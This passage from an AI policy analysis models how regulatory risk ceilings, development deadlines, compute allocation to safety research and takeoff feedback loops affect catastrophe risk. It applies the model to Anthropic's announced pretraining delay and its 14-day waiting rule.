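Productivity matters much more if the regulator promises a particular level of safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe at or below about 1.6% for each of three companies, and to let no level of capability arrive more than 12 months late. The deadline reflects the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

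Without safety knowledge, the state risk of the final model would be 57 times the ceiling. Safety research therefore has to halve it about 5.8 times. Even with all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the company needs at least 17.2 months. If safety research is only a fraction a as productive as in the main scenario, it needs 17.2/a months. Takeoff may last at most 30 months (18 plus 12), so

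17.2/a ≤ 30, which means a ≥ 0.57.

If the regulator cannot rule out a productivity below 0.57, no division of compute can guarantee that both promises are kept. The 0.57 figure is a minimum requirement, because a company that put all its compute into safety for the whole period would never develop the final model.

Gan then constructs a policy that works if productivity is at least 0.69. For the first year, the company stops capability research and puts all its compute into safety. It then follows its full-speed development schedule exactly one year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so the same research takes 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, and the rest can go to safety. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any policy could keep both promises.

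This policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe if productivity is 0.69. But customers get no service for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the main scenario's, a 7.5-month learning period is enough and the loss falls to about 4%. Evidence about safety research is therefore valuable even if it doesn't improve the research itself.

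Learning first works well only if early knowledge still applies to later models. If half of that knowledge becomes useless during takeoff and stronger models make safety research three times as productive, the best time for a 12-month pause moves from the start to about month nine. A pause that late would violate the ceiling in this scenario, so the regulator would have to loosen the ceiling or give up the deadline.

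### What depends on the feedback loop

Most of the formal results in both papers hold for any positive, continuous φ, so they apply whether the loop accelerates sharply, levels off, or doesn't exist. For example, the minimum productivity for keeping both promises depends on how long takeoff lasts but not on what makes it fast. Learning first and developing later also works for any φ, because the company repeats the same research with the same amount of compute. But this strategy relies on compute growing, so that the repeated research takes only a small share of the total. With a fixed stock of chips, that research would take half of all compute.

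The actual percentages are another matter, as they come from judgments and assumptions.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from | What happens if it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff | 18 months | AI Futures Project's example | At 36 months, early safety research paid for by customers lowers the risk to 25% instead of 51%, and the threshold for who pays is 61% |
| Increase in research productivity | Tenfold | Gan's assumption | The threshold is 79% for a threefold increase and 54% for a thirtyfold one |
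| Catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's example | At 25%, the risk falls to 14%, and the threshold stays the same |
| Catastrophe after a 12-month pause | 40% | The example's figure for strict regulation, which Gan treats as a pause | At 30% or 50%, the lowest risk with customers paying is 43% or 58% |
| Value of extra service to customers | Square root | Gan's assumption | If it levels off much faster, capability research should pay |

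Li Gan's tests therefore show that the length of takeoff has a large effect on the amount of risk but very little on whether compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. The increase in research productivity matters more to that choice. With no increase and takeoff still at 18 months, the same formula gives a threshold of about 97%. That is just above the 95% of compute that customers could receive after takeoff, so capability research would become the slightly better source. An allocator who doubts the feedback loop therefore has more reason to ask companies to slow capability research.

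The 18-month takeoff depends on more chips as well as better AI. The next table shows the scenario recalculated with one or both removed, but with the same starting pace and the same danger at each level of capability.

| What speeds up research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI and more chips | 18 months | 75% |
| More chips only | 30 months | 75% |
| Better AI only | 32 months | 63% |
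| Neither | 81 months | 38% |

Removing the loop adds a year to takeoff but does not reduce the risk. The extra year of safety research helps, but the company also spends about five times as long at the most dangerous levels of capability, which cancels the benefit. This result depends on assuming that half of the danger at full speed is state risk. If all of it were step risk, removing the loop would lower the chance of catastrophe to a little over 50%.

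The takeoffs in the two middle rows are almost the same length but have quite different risks. A forecast of how long takeoff will last is therefore not enough to estimate the danger, even in a model with only one company and one kind of catastrophe.

### Anthropic's delay

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capability teams to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). In the model's terms, some of the resources for the extra safety work come from capability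 research.

StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes a passage that calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. Both views can be right, since a delay can erase much of one company's lead without changing the overall date by much.

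The delay is also limited to pretraining and does not cover all of Anthropic's research and development, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out. Under Gan's equations, if the company stopped all capability research for six weeks at the start of takeoff, it would finish only 15 days late, because it would have more chips for the research that remained. If it stopped only pretraining, and pretraining used between a quarter and a third of research compute, it would finish two to three days late. These shares are invented, so the result is only an illustration.

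The effect of a delay depends on the mechanism:

- If chips keep doubling but there is no feedback loop, a complete six-week stop delays the end of takeoff by about 8 days, because the company has longer to catch up.
- If the number of chips is fixed, the same stop costs the full six weeks, with or without a loop.
- If progress requires ever larger training runs, other research cannot replace the delayed run, so the company's next model could arrive six weeks late.
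- Under gradual diffusion, six weeks makes almost no difference to hospitals and other users that take years to adopt a model.

Kaplan's evidence that most recent gains came from better algorithms supports a short delay, because work on algorithms can continue while pretraining waits.

Anthropic will also try a rule aimed directly at the feedback loop. For 14 days after training each new frontier model, it will not use that model for capabilities research. This is a small version of a proposed legal speed limit, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists among five principles for legislation in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested such waits in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, and found that a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days.

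The rule applies to every new model, so the total delay is longer than a single wait. It is still fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of models were needed, as Häggström optimistically assumes, the waits themselves would add up to only 84 days.

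A regulator who doesn't know the mechanism can use a waiting rule without first estimating the loop's probability. The wait slows the loop if new models greatly speed up research, and when they don't, the company loses little by waiting. But the rule can also prolong the most dangerous part of takeoff. Gan finds that if safety research achieves nothing, making the company use models from 21 months earlier raises the chance of catastrophe by 17 percentage points.

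The number of days gained also measures only part of the effect of Anthropic's decision. At the rate in the model, three extra days of ordinary safety research would remove less than 1% of later danger. Doubling safety's share of compute from 5% to 10% for 18 months would make the final AI model about 27% less dangerous, even with no delay. Moving staff and compute to safety may therefore matter more than the delay, if the change lasts.

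Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence, even with AI's help. On that view, getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown that long would probably also require an international agreement.
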